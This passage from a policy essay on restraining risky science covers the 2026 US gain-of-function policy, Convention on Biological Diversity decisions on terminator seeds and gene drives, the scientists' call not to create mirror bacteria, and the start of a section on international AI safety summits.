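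The same method does not directly bind privately funded laboratories in the United States. The NIH guidelines of 1976 had this gap, and Congress left it open in 2022 by limiting its instructions to federally funded research. The 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require further legislation.

They did try to use federal funding to influence research it doesn't pay for. An institution that accepts any federal funding for life sciences must now check all of its research in the field and report potentially dangerous projects every year, including those funded by private donors. It must identify these privately funded projects, but the policy only encourages it to stop them. The policy also encourages institutions without federal funding to set up similar oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect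 their chances of receiving federal funds later. Universities have reason to heed this warning, but companies that never intend to apply for federal funds do not.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Every American rule on this research since 2013 has depended partly on what an experiment is likely to produce. Some researchers objected that nobody can know this in advance, and that there would be no reason to do the experiment if they could. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous result has to apply before the result exists. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they have to apply capability thresholds to a model before training it.

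The 2024 policy tried to make the prediction less subjective. It counted an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if experts in the field would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it possible but highly unlikely. The 2026 policy uses almost the same words to define research that has the potential for a listed outcome. If a virologist thinks an experiment has a 3% chance of making a virus spread more easily, this wording would let one colleague call that chance non-trivial, given what is at stake, and another call it highly unlikely.

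The grant applicant is usually the first to predict what an experiment will produce. In the Wuhan case, NIH relied partly on a measurement instead. It decided that the project fell outside the funding pause, but required the researchers to stop and report if any of their new viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Such a measurement is much harder to dispute than a prediction, but it can be made only after the virus exists.

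The 2026 policy relies on researchers' forecasts, backed by penalties. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If a project unexpectedly produces a banned result, the lead researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Under the earlier rules, a researcher who was unsure had good reason to decide that no review was necessary. The new penalties give cautious researchers a reason to seek review, and some may drop useful experiments to avoid the risk of a penalty.

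### Harm to useful work and weak review

Researchers have complained about lost work since the first funding pause. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the pause left many unsure how to proceed. The complaints grew sharper in 2026, when the American Society for Microbiology warned that the banned categories were so broad that the country would be less able to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

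The tuberculosis projects are the best evidence for this complaint. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it differs greatly from the fast-moving viruses that prompted the first two pauses. Huxiu also reports that officials stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. The independent review body may eventually clear many of these projects, but waiting for its decision delays them.

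Critics of the research have long argued that the reviews were too weak and too secretive. Biosafety Now's *New USG DURC policy* objected that under the 2024 policy the department that funded risky experiments would also judge their threat to national security. One critic told the *New York Times* that the government still planned to keep the details of its reviews from the public (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Four reviews in seven years give these critics a strong case. The 2026 policy addresses some of their objections by creating a single review body, which must publish a yearly report and whose members must have no conflicts of interest. However, the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision on each grant.

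Some experts share both concerns. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, was cautiously optimistic about the 2024 policy because she thought officials could apply it without discouraging necessary research, but she believes the 2026 version is meant to discourage all kinds of work on infectious diseases. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the 2014 pause "really excellent news" and has campaigned for stricter controls ever since. Yet he says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the new policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

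## Decisions on terminator seeds and gene drives under the Convention on Biological Diversity

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), the main global treaty on protecting nature, tried to restrain two uses of genetic engineering outside the laboratory: terminator seeds and gene drives. Terminator seeds grow into normal plants whose own seeds are sterile. Gene drives are engineered genes that spread through a wild population. A funder can stop virus research by withholding money, but the CBD's members had no comparable power over these technologies.

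### Recommendations from a binding treaty

The convention came into force in December 1993 and has 196 parties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). It binds them to general duties, such as controlling the risks of releasing modified organisms. About every two years, delegates meet as the Conference of the Parties to decide what those duties require. Their decisions on new technologies mostly begin with words like "recommends" or "calls upon", and a government that ignores such a decision breaks no legal obligation. A binding treaty can therefore produce much soft law. The decisions may still influence how governments interpret their binding duties, which Guzman and Meyer identify as one function of nonbinding rules.

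The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they adopt decisions by consensus, meaning that nobody present formally objects. At the October 2026 meeting in Yerevan, Armenia's presidency drafted compromises after closed talks among ministers, and the president adopted them after hearing no objection. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *CBD-COP17* (2026) reports that proposed wording on transforming the world's economic and financial systems was dropped during the negotiations. Consensus makes it awkward for a government to disown a text later, the way Britain and others disowned the cloning declaration, but it also gives every party a veto. The UN General Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus, in 2024.

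The United States signed the convention in 1993 but never ratified it. Apart from the Vatican, it is the only state outside the treaty, although it attends the meetings as an observer (La Nación, *Las negociaciones globales sobre la naturaleza terminan con brechas persistentes*). Its absence from the treaty was a serious gap for terminator seeds, which were an American invention.

### Decision V/5 on sterile seeds

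In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company, obtained a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile by adding three genes. The first could make a toxin that kills the plant embryo, but a stretch of DNA blocked that gene. The second could remove the block, and the third kept the second switched off while the company multiplied its seed. Just before sale, the company would soak the seed in an antibiotic that switched on the second gene. The farmer's crop would then grow normally, and the toxin would act only late in the season, inside the new seeds.

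Many farmers in poor countries save part of each harvest to sow the next year, and crops that produce sterile seed would have forced them to buy seed every season. Campaigners called the method of making such crops terminator technology. The official term, genetic use restriction technology, also covers plants with a trait, such as pest resistance, that works only after the farmer applies a particular chemical.

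The parties addressed both kinds in Nairobi in May 2000. In decision V/5, they recommended that governments refuse field tests of products containing the technology until "appropriate scientific data" could justify them. The condition for commercial use was stricter. Authorised, strictly controlled studies first had to examine the effects on ecosystems, farmers' livelihoods, food security and human health, and establish how people could use the products safely and beneficially.

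*Convention on Biological Diversity COP V* (2000), a report in the conservation journal *Oryx*, described the decision on terminator seeds as a call for a moratorium. It was closer to a ban conditional on safety, since it had no end date. The campaign group GRAIN considered the wording relatively strong and, in *Sprouting up*, recalled long and tricky negotiations over a draft from 1999.

The conditions for lifting the ban had two weaknesses. The parties named no body to decide when the data were good enough, so each government could judge for itself. The conditions were also partly circular, because much of the evidence about a plant's ecological effects comes from field tests, which governments were not supposed to approve until they had such evidence. Greenhouse experiments could supply some of the evidence, but a strict government could have kept the ban in place indefinitely.

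### The attempt to move to case-by-case approval

The parties reaffirmed the key paragraph in 2002, in a decision that the CBD still lists. The main challenge came in January 2006 at a preparatory meeting in Granada, Spain, where Australia, supported by Canada and New Zealand, proposed that governments assess terminator seeds case by case.

Case-by-case assessment would have removed most of the restriction in V/5. Suppose a company applied to a ministry to test a sterile cotton plant. Under V/5, the ministry was supposed to refuse while the data on sterile-seed technology remained inadequate, however promising that cotton looked. Under case-by-case assessment, it could approve the trial because the company's own file seemed satisfactory.

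According to the World Rainforest Movement, which campaigned against the technology, companies also told the parties that they needed sterility to stop genetically engineered trees from contaminating other forests. This safety argument was reasonable in principle, and researchers had applied the same idea when they used weakened bacteria after Asilomar. But the sterility would have to be nearly complete, which nobody had demonstrated in the field.

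The full conference, meeting in Curitiba, Brazil, that March, dropped the case-by-case wording and reaffirmed V/5. The need for consensus, which had made it hard to agree on a strong text in 2000, now protected V/5 because governments that wanted to weaken it needed everyone else's consent.

### Why nobody sold sterile seeds

No company has ever sold terminator seeds, but much of the move away from the technology came before the parties to the Convention acted. In 1998 an international network of public crop-research centres promised to keep the technology out of its breeding material, and India's government announced its opposition. In October 1999, seven months before decision V/5, Monsanto pledged not to commercialise sterile seeds. The company, which was then trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, made the pledge in an open letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large funder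 of crop research. The president had urged Monsanto to give up the technology.

Farmers' opposition is the best explanation for that pledge. Monsanto had a large business in other genetically modified crops, which sterile seeds were making harder to defend. It also had other ways to discourage seed saving, including patents, contracts with farmers and hybrid varieties, whose offspring do not reliably keep the parents' qualities. Technical difficulty also contributed, since three added genes had to work together in almost every seed of a commercial crop.

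Monsanto's promise was less secure than it looked. The company later described it as applying to food crops, which left out cotton. In 2007 Monsanto bought Delta and Pine Land, which had made no such promise.

Some countries set firmer limits in national law. India's plant variety law of 2001 refuses registration to varieties that contain the technology, and Brazil's biosafety law of 2005 bans its use, sale and patenting. India had taken its position before V/5, so the decision cannot have caused it. V/5 may have influenced Brazil's law, but the dates alone don't prove it.

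V/5 therefore probably did little to start the restraint, but it may have done more to preserve it. By 2006 the first wave of protest had passed, Delta and Pine Land still held its patent, and several governments wanted to make approval easier. Because V/5 was already in place, opponents of easier approval only had to prevent consensus on changing it. Still, even if the decision had been relaxed in 2006, companies might not have sold any terminator seeds, given the state of the technology and their other options.

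### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring. In an insect that inherits one copy of a gene drive, the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. As a result, nearly all of the insect's offspring inherit the drive.

Suppose 1% of the copies of a gene in a mosquito population carry a drive that works perfectly and does not harm its carriers. If *q* is the share in one generation, the share in the next is 1 − (1 − *q*)². The share rises from 1% to about 2%, then 4%, and exceeds 92% by the eighth generation. With ordinary inheritance, it would stay at around 1%. Real drives spread less effectively because mutations can make insects resistant to them and some are designed to reduce fertility.

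Even a small gene drive trial is unusually risky because a research team may be unable to recall an effective drive, whereas a company can destroy a test plot of cotton. Mosquitoes carrying a drive can also cross borders. Researchers are working on drives that fade out after some generations, which would make trials easier to reverse.

### Why the parties refused a moratorium in 2018

Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) describes how gene drives came to be discussed under the convention. In 2006 the parties asked their scientific advisers to look for new issues, and they later took up synthetic biology, which uses genetic engineering and related tools to design and modify living things. In 2015 a CBD report warned that gene drives could have undesired consequences, and the next year the parties noted that their earlier call for precaution could apply to some organisms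 containing gene drives.

Campaigners wanted a full moratorium on gene drives at the conference in Egypt in November 2018. ETC Group (2018), which opposes the technology, recorded in a log of the talks that a closed group was discussing delegates' divergent views on a moratorium. Because decisions required consensus, supporters had to persuade every government, including African ones that hoped to use gene drives against malaria. They could not, so the parties looked for conditions that both sides would accept.

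In decision 14/19, the parties called on governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider releasing gene-drive organisms only when three conditions held, as quoted by ETC Group:

- Experts have carried out scientifically sound risk assessments, case by case.
- Measures to avoid or minimise harm are in place, "as appropriate".
- Where appropriate, somebody has "sought or obtained" the consent or approval of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

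These conditions also apply to experimental releases, which is important because an organism may spread from a trial. But the consent condition is weak, because "sought or obtained" could allow a government to proceed after a village refuses. In the preceding paragraph of the CBD's *Synthetic biology*, the parties only noted their experts' view that free, prior and informed consent "might be warranted".

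| | Terminator seeds, decision V/5 | Gene drives, decision 14/19 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Field tests and commercial use | Any release, including experiments |
| Default | Governments should refuse approval | Governments may consider a release that meets the conditions |
| Evidence required | Adequate data on the technology's effects | A risk assessment of the particular release |
| Consent of affected communities | Not a condition | To be sought or obtained, where appropriate |
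| Who judges | Each government | Each government |

The parties thus chose a case-by-case approach for gene drives, twelve years after rejecting one for terminator seeds. One reason is that sterile seeds were expected to profit seed companies at farmers' expense, whereas the leading gene-drive project was a non-profit effort to reduce malaria.

Some campaigners against gene drives welcomed the decision as a serious constraint, but Guy Kastler of the peasant movement La Via Campesina said in a press release, quoted by Intellectual Property Watch (2018), that the UN should have adopted a clear moratorium. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024), a coalition that favours such research, later called the decision "cautious but supportive" in a position paper. The supporters' reading is closer to the wording, since a government can release a gene drive after completing the required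 steps.

### What decision 14/19 changed

The decision's clearest product is additional guidance, which is voluntary, on assessing the risks of gene drives. The convention's biosafety agreement, the Cartagena Protocol, already requires risk assessments for many modified organisms that cross borders, but regulators had never assessed a gene drive for release. The parties asked for the additional guidance in 2022. Brinda Dass, a member of the expert group that wrote it, said in IPS's *Biodiversity Meet Suggests Guidelines on Synthetic Biology* (2024) that the group had concentrated on mosquitoes because work on them was closest to use. She also said that almost all African delegations had accepted the document. Dass leads gene-drive policy at an American foundation, so she is not a neutral observer. Target Malaria, a non-profit project, reports that the parties welcomed the guidance later in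 2024.

It is harder to show that the decision stopped anything. As of November 2026, nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*, which summarises reporting by SciDev.Net. Target Malaria still does all of its gene-drive research in contained laboratories and hopes to run field trials in an African country by 2030. The state of the science is enough to explain why there have been no releases so far. The decision's conditions will be tested only when a team has a mosquito ready and a government wants to approve its release.

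The most important decision in the field so far came from the government of Burkina Faso, which suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria replied that it had complied with national law since 2012. The mosquitoes it had released in the country were genetically modified but carried no gene drive, so the conditions in decision 14/19 did not apply to them. In Uganda, by contrast, two national authorities approved imports of a modified strain that produces mostly male mosquitoes, which do not transmit malaria. That strain also has no gene drive, and scientists in Uganda are studying it in containment.

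### The conservation union's vote in 2025

Supporters of a moratorium tried again at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Its members, which include governments and private conservation groups, make decisions by voting, unlike the parties to the CBD. At their congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members considered Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on the genetic engineering of wild species, and Motion 087, a policy on synthetic biology that had gone through two years of consultation.

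IUCN members rejected the moratorium and adopted the policy. Down To Earth's *Amid concurrence and disagreement over various issues, SBSTTA28 ends in Nairobi* (2026) describes the vote on the moratorium as close, a sign that conservationists remained divided. The adopted policy, published by IUCN (2025), covers the assessment of risks and benefits, prior consent and the fair sharing of benefits. It contains many of the same requests as decision 14/19 and has no more legal force.

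Supporters of the moratorium argued that engineered wild organisms could spread beyond anyone's control. Opponents did not want to give up a possible conservation tool. News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on Synthetic Biology for Conservation* (2025) reports, for example, that researchers in Hawaii are studying gene drives in the laboratory as a way to control avian malaria, which threatens endangered native birds.

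### Would a moratorium deny poor countries a tool against malaria?

The World Health Organization recorded 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with Africa the worst affected region. Yacine Djibo, founder of the health advocacy group Speak Up Africa, praised the IUCN vote because it "keeps all potential options on the table" (The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course*). If a gene drive could eventually prevent even a tenth of current deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths. Few of those deaths would be in the rich countries where many campaigners and funders are based.

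Critics reply that the benefits are unproven. Third World Network (2026), a research and advocacy group, attributes claims of benefits to commercial and other vested interests, although this explanation fits a seed company better than a non-profit malaria project. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition monitoring biotechnology in Burkina Faso, wants a moratorium on the research because reducing mosquito populations could affect the environment unpredictably. Africans are therefore on both sides of the argument, and one African government has ended a project in its country.

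The harm from a moratorium would depend on its timing and scope. A ban on releases that ended before a gene-drive mosquito was ready would not directly delay its use, though it might drive away the funders and scientists needed to develop it. If the technology works, a ban that lasted into the 2030s, or covered laboratory research as Tapsoba wants, could lead to preventable deaths. The objection is much weaker against decision 14/19, which allows a government to approve trials after an assessment.

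But leaving each country free to decide does not protect its neighbours. If one government approved a strong gene drive, mosquitoes could carry it into a country that had refused. The Cartagena Protocol requires governments to notify neighbours that might be affected by an accidental spread, but it gives them no veto. Ifedayo Adetifa, who formerly led Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves and own the data. He also asks who would be liable for any harm, and whether anyone could stop a release once it had begun.

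### The 2026 meeting in Yerevan

By 2026 the argument had shifted from a moratorium to what help poor countries needed. Supporters argued in the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA-28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) that countries needed the capacity to develop and benefit from the technology rather than more assessments. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) argued that countries first needed the ability to assess and regulate it. Each side could present its position as a defence of national sovereignty.

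Negotiators met in Nairobi in July to prepare a plan for sharing money, training and technology, but they could not agree on whether to create another expert group. The draft they sent to Yerevan, CBD's *Synthetic biology* (2026), has brackets, which usually mark disagreement, around its first operative words. The parties had not settled whether to "adopt" the plan or only "take note of" it, or whether to call it voluntary.

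The conference closed on 31 October after adopting nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of modified organisms. CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) mentions these two only in a list of topics and reports no moratorium. The parties will next meet in Ecuador in 2028, when Target Malaria may be close to asking an African government for permission for its first gene-drive trial.

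## The call not to create mirror bacteria

In December 2024, a group of scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria. No one has made such bacteria, whereas laboratories already keep mosquitoes that carry gene drives, and governments are debating whether to release them.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Living things almost always use just one form of each. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms and could be made only in a laboratory. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one because it works in small steps and could not reverse all of an organism's molecules at once.

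Chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades. The body breaks them down slowly and the immune system largely ignores them, which are useful qualities in a medicine. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. The same qualities would be alarming in mirror bacteria because bacteria can multiply.

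### How the would-be builders changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that the group hoped to learn how cells work and to use the microbes to make drugs. The foundation then funded a team to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese, German and European funders paid for related work. Chemists had warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, but John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the 2019 meeting, recalls that no immunologist attended.

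The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying Kevin Esvelt, a gene drive pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks. In 2022 Esvelt described his worry about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him. During 2023 and 2024 a growing group tried and failed to disprove the idea that mirror cells would be catastrophic. The group persuaded other scientists, including Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the National Science Foundation grant.

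### What the 38 scientists recommended

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report, warned against creating mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India and the United States.

They argued that humans, animals and plants might fail to detect mirror bacteria or fight them off, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also have little effect on mirror bacteria. If mirror bacteria escaped, they could persist outdoors and keep infecting new hosts. The authors could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They expected medicines and resistant crops to protect only a small part of what was at risk,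 because nobody could use them across whole ecosystems.

All of this is inference from existing biology. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The authors judged that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances.

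"Confronting risks of mirror life", published in *Science* in 2024, concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". On that basis, it made separate recommendations for different kinds of work.

| Work | Recommendation in December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria | Do not permit it; funders should make clear that they will not support it |
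| Producing a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins | Take steps to prevent it |
| Buying certain mirror building blocks of DNA and RNA | Consider monitoring purchases |
| Making mirror molecules for medicine or research | No new restrictions |
| Most research on synthetic cells, built from non-living parts | Continue |

Like the 2015 statement on heritable genome editing, the call not to create mirror bacteria opposes the work unless there is compelling evidence that it is safe, but it does not also require public consent. It still leaves open who would judge the evidence and how much would be compelling.

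The condition may also be impossible to meet in full. Members of the National University of Singapore point out in the Straits Times article that nobody can confirm how mirror bacteria would fare in the wild, or how deadly they would be, without creating them. The decision on terminator seeds by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity has a similar circularity. Safe experiments can address part of the question, however, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has listed such studies and offers grants for them. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that its first computer simulations suggested few existing antibiotics would work, while the evidence on immune evasion is less certain. If the immune system recognises mirror molecules well, the case for the ban would be much weaker, though the ecological fears would remain.

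The prohibition also covers bacteria that scientists have deliberately crippled so that they cannot live outside the laboratory. After Asilomar, researchers won permission to do more by using crippled strains. Adamala and colleagues rejected this approach for mirror bacteria. In their view, the danger would begin with the first success, however careful the laboratory, because such safeguards can fail through evolution or human error, and because anyone who had a crippled mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

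### From a journal article to funding rules

At the Asilomar anniversary summit in February 2025, one of the 27 entreaties repeated the call not to create mirror bacteria, in nearly the same conditional form. Some of its signatories warned in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint would not be enough and that governments needed to turn it into lasting policy.

The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that scientists involved in the warning helped to found, has been the main organiser since then. In 2025 it brought researchers together at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester, and a third conference followed in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. According to Nautilus, the Manchester meeting dealt with ethics and diplomacy as well as safety. The fund also asked the US National Academies for a workshop on governing the technical milestones that come before a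 mirror bacterium.

Some international bodies responded to the warning more strongly than others. UNESCO's bioethics committee, which had recommended action on cloning for years without persuading governments, called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In February 2026, WHO set out the risks, quoted the scientists' recommendation and referred governments to its existing voluntary framework for the life sciences, but did not itself call for a ban. A month later, *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

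None of these texts is binding, but some research funders have acted. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have announced that they will not support work towards mirror organisms. Britain's public research funder did less, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with a risk of misuse.

The firmest rule against creating mirror bacteria is in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote added in that policy counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so no federal agency may fund it. The policy is dated 20 July and was released on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Three days after the release, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Principles for Communicating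 the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not articulated policy responses, which suggests that the rule was released with little publicity.

The *Science* article is very probably why the American policy includes mirror organisms. Relman had briefed the White House and others had met with NIH before the article appeared, and the policy came 19 months after it. Unlike the scientists' version, the official ban has no condition for lifting it, and it applies only to federally funded work.

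Some specialists think all this is too little. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on work that leads directly to mirror life, which he considers a simple request. Sana Zakaria of the research organisation RAND Europe found that many officials and scientists thought self-regulation might be enough until her team took them through scenarios of how it could fail. One proposal from these discussions is to ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, which is legally binding but has no inspectors.

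### RAND's strategy and the problem of rivals

In July 2026, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues proposed in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the United States begin by cooperating with China. Scientists from the two countries would share risk assessments and work openly. The United States would avoid statements that might start a race, and would commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspected another country of doing so.

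The reason for the last recommendation, which sounds naive by the standards of arms control, is that a mirror organism could spread across the world whoever made it. A country that matched a rival's programme would therefore only add a second source of the same danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and gave their owners a strategic advantage that mirror bacteria could not match.

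The reasoning fails for a government that does not believe the science. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that some people may reject the warnings, trust their own containment or imagine mirror life as a weapon they could control. Sharing the evidence with potential rivals therefore matters as much as any pledge. At a Geneva discussion in June 2026, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), someone asked how the rest of the world could hold countries to account if only a dozen could do this research. Panellists cited the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, which in their view lasted because its benefits were widely shared. However, countries that gave up those chemicals could see progress as the chemicals disappeared from the market, and there is no similar way to measure progress with mirror bacteria because they have never existed.

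### Where permitted work should end

There is fairly broad agreement that mirror bacteria should not be created. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told Ornes he thinks nobody really believes, on present evidence, that anyone should make mirror life. The dispute is about the steps leading up to it, which use much of the same science as useful drugs.

The disagreement centres on the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala and others would forbid a mirror version because they think the remaining steps to a living organism would then be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, believes that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does, and that making them would still be far from making anything alive. Fady would prefer that nobody made them, but could accept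 their use outside cells if nobody ever put one into an organism or a synthetic cell.

A drug company that built a mirror ribosome to make a longer-lasting kidney medicine would comply with the two firmest recommendations of 2024, because it would not be doing research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria" and a ribosome is not a complete set of mirror proteins. The American footnote does not mention ribosomes. Under Fady's compromise the company could proceed, but others would have to trust it, and everyone who later learned its method, to stop at the ribosome.

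The Singapore hosts suggest gradually tightening scrutiny as research begins to combine capabilities that lead towards a living mirror cell. Gérard Escher, a senior adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, would instead set a few clear and narrow red lines. Kalra and colleagues doubt that any adaptive approach can offer much protection, because there are few reliable early warning signs. Graduated scrutiny depends on somebody recognising the dangerous stage before a laboratory passes it. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that no established mechanism exists for deciding which research to restrict and which only to monitor. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit NTI, calls for scientists and security experts to define those boundaries together.

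Permitted research continues to bring mirror bacteria closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that grew and divided for a few generations, and chemists have become more efficient at making large mirror proteins. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January that sufficiently powerful AI could bring mirror bacteria much closer. The estimate that mirror bacteria are at least a decade away dates from 2024, and the Singapore hosts no longer think the remaining time is as comfortable as it seemed. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* cites a warning in the technical report that well-intentioned research, if left to itself, would probably lead to mirror life. A rule based only on researchers' goals would do little to prevent that.

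### Scientists who think the danger overstated

Zhu has made the leading case against early restrictions. He considers mirror organisms far beyond present science. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) stresses that dozens of groups, some at drug companies, have worked on mirror molecules for three decades. According to *Mirror Life*, an online essay on his argument, he compares a ban now to banning alternating current before electrification, or molecular cloning before it was used to make insulin.

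Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Adamala and colleagues accept that such bacteria would find less to eat, but think the absence of predators might make up for it. Other sceptics point to glycans, sugar-based molecules that occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on germs, and that the immune system can recognise in either form. This objection is serious because the rest of the argument follows from the claim that the immune system would miss mirror bacteria. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who joined the warning, was also sceptical at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he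 realised that the immune response might fail earlier, because the cells that first detect invaders might not detect mirror bacteria.

Critics have also asked who funds the warnings. According to GESDA, mainstream public funders supported the early science, while much of the funding for the warnings comes from philanthropies concerned with threats to human survival. Coefficient Giving funded Esvelt's research and helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Zhu has an interest in opposing a broad ban because it would harm his own research. But several of the authors argued against their own interests, since they gave up a project they had hoped to complete.

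Most of these objections are stronger against limits on mirror molecules and ribosomes than against the central prohibition. Alternating current and cloned insulin were useful in themselves, whereas WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, and expects chemistry to supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. The world would lose little by forgoing mirror bacteria even if Ellington is right, but making them could cause irreversible harm if Adamala is right. A ban on mirror ribosomes would slow drug research, so it needs better evidence than anyone yet has.

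### Two years without a mirror bacterium

An opinion article in Mint states that the moratorium on mirror life has held and attributes this to five conditions, including a small research community and a lack of commercial investment. Ireland reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

The absence of mirror bacteria does not show whether laboratories have complied with the call. If the scientists' estimate was right, there was almost no chance that anyone would create one by December 2026, even if every laboratory ignored the call. The same was true of human cloning until 2013.

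Better evidence comes from work that people could have done and chose not to do. Ireland describes the publicly funded projects on mirror cells as scaled back or abandoned, and funders that might have paid for new ones have publicly refused. The article did not cause all of these changes. Adamala and Glass, for instance, had changed their minds during the investigation that led up to it. This evidence also does not cover secret or private work. Because the central recommendation depends on a researcher's intent, a visitor to a laboratory that makes mirror proteins might be unable to tell a breach from ordinary drug development. Kalra and colleagues also note that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell.

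Restraint will become harder if permitted research makes mirror bacteria feasible to build and someone sees a way to profit from them. Glass told Noema that he can imagine a future drug company promising to build mirror life that is completely safe because it will be contained.

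## International AI declarations and company safety commitments since 2023

Biologists who agreed not to create mirror bacteria gave up something that did not yet exist, whereas AI companies already sell frontier models and can make a great deal of money from each new one. Since 2023, governments have discussed the dangers of these models at a series of summits, and the companies have made safety commitments. The summit declarations do not restrict training, but one of the company commitments does, at least on paper.

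### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China according to Computer Weekly's list, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing, according to the extract in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023). They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration left each government to write its own policies and included no promise to delay AI development.

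A smaller group signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to that declaration, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The leaders agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The UK government expected the institutes to share information about models' capabilities and risks, and to monitor safety incidents.

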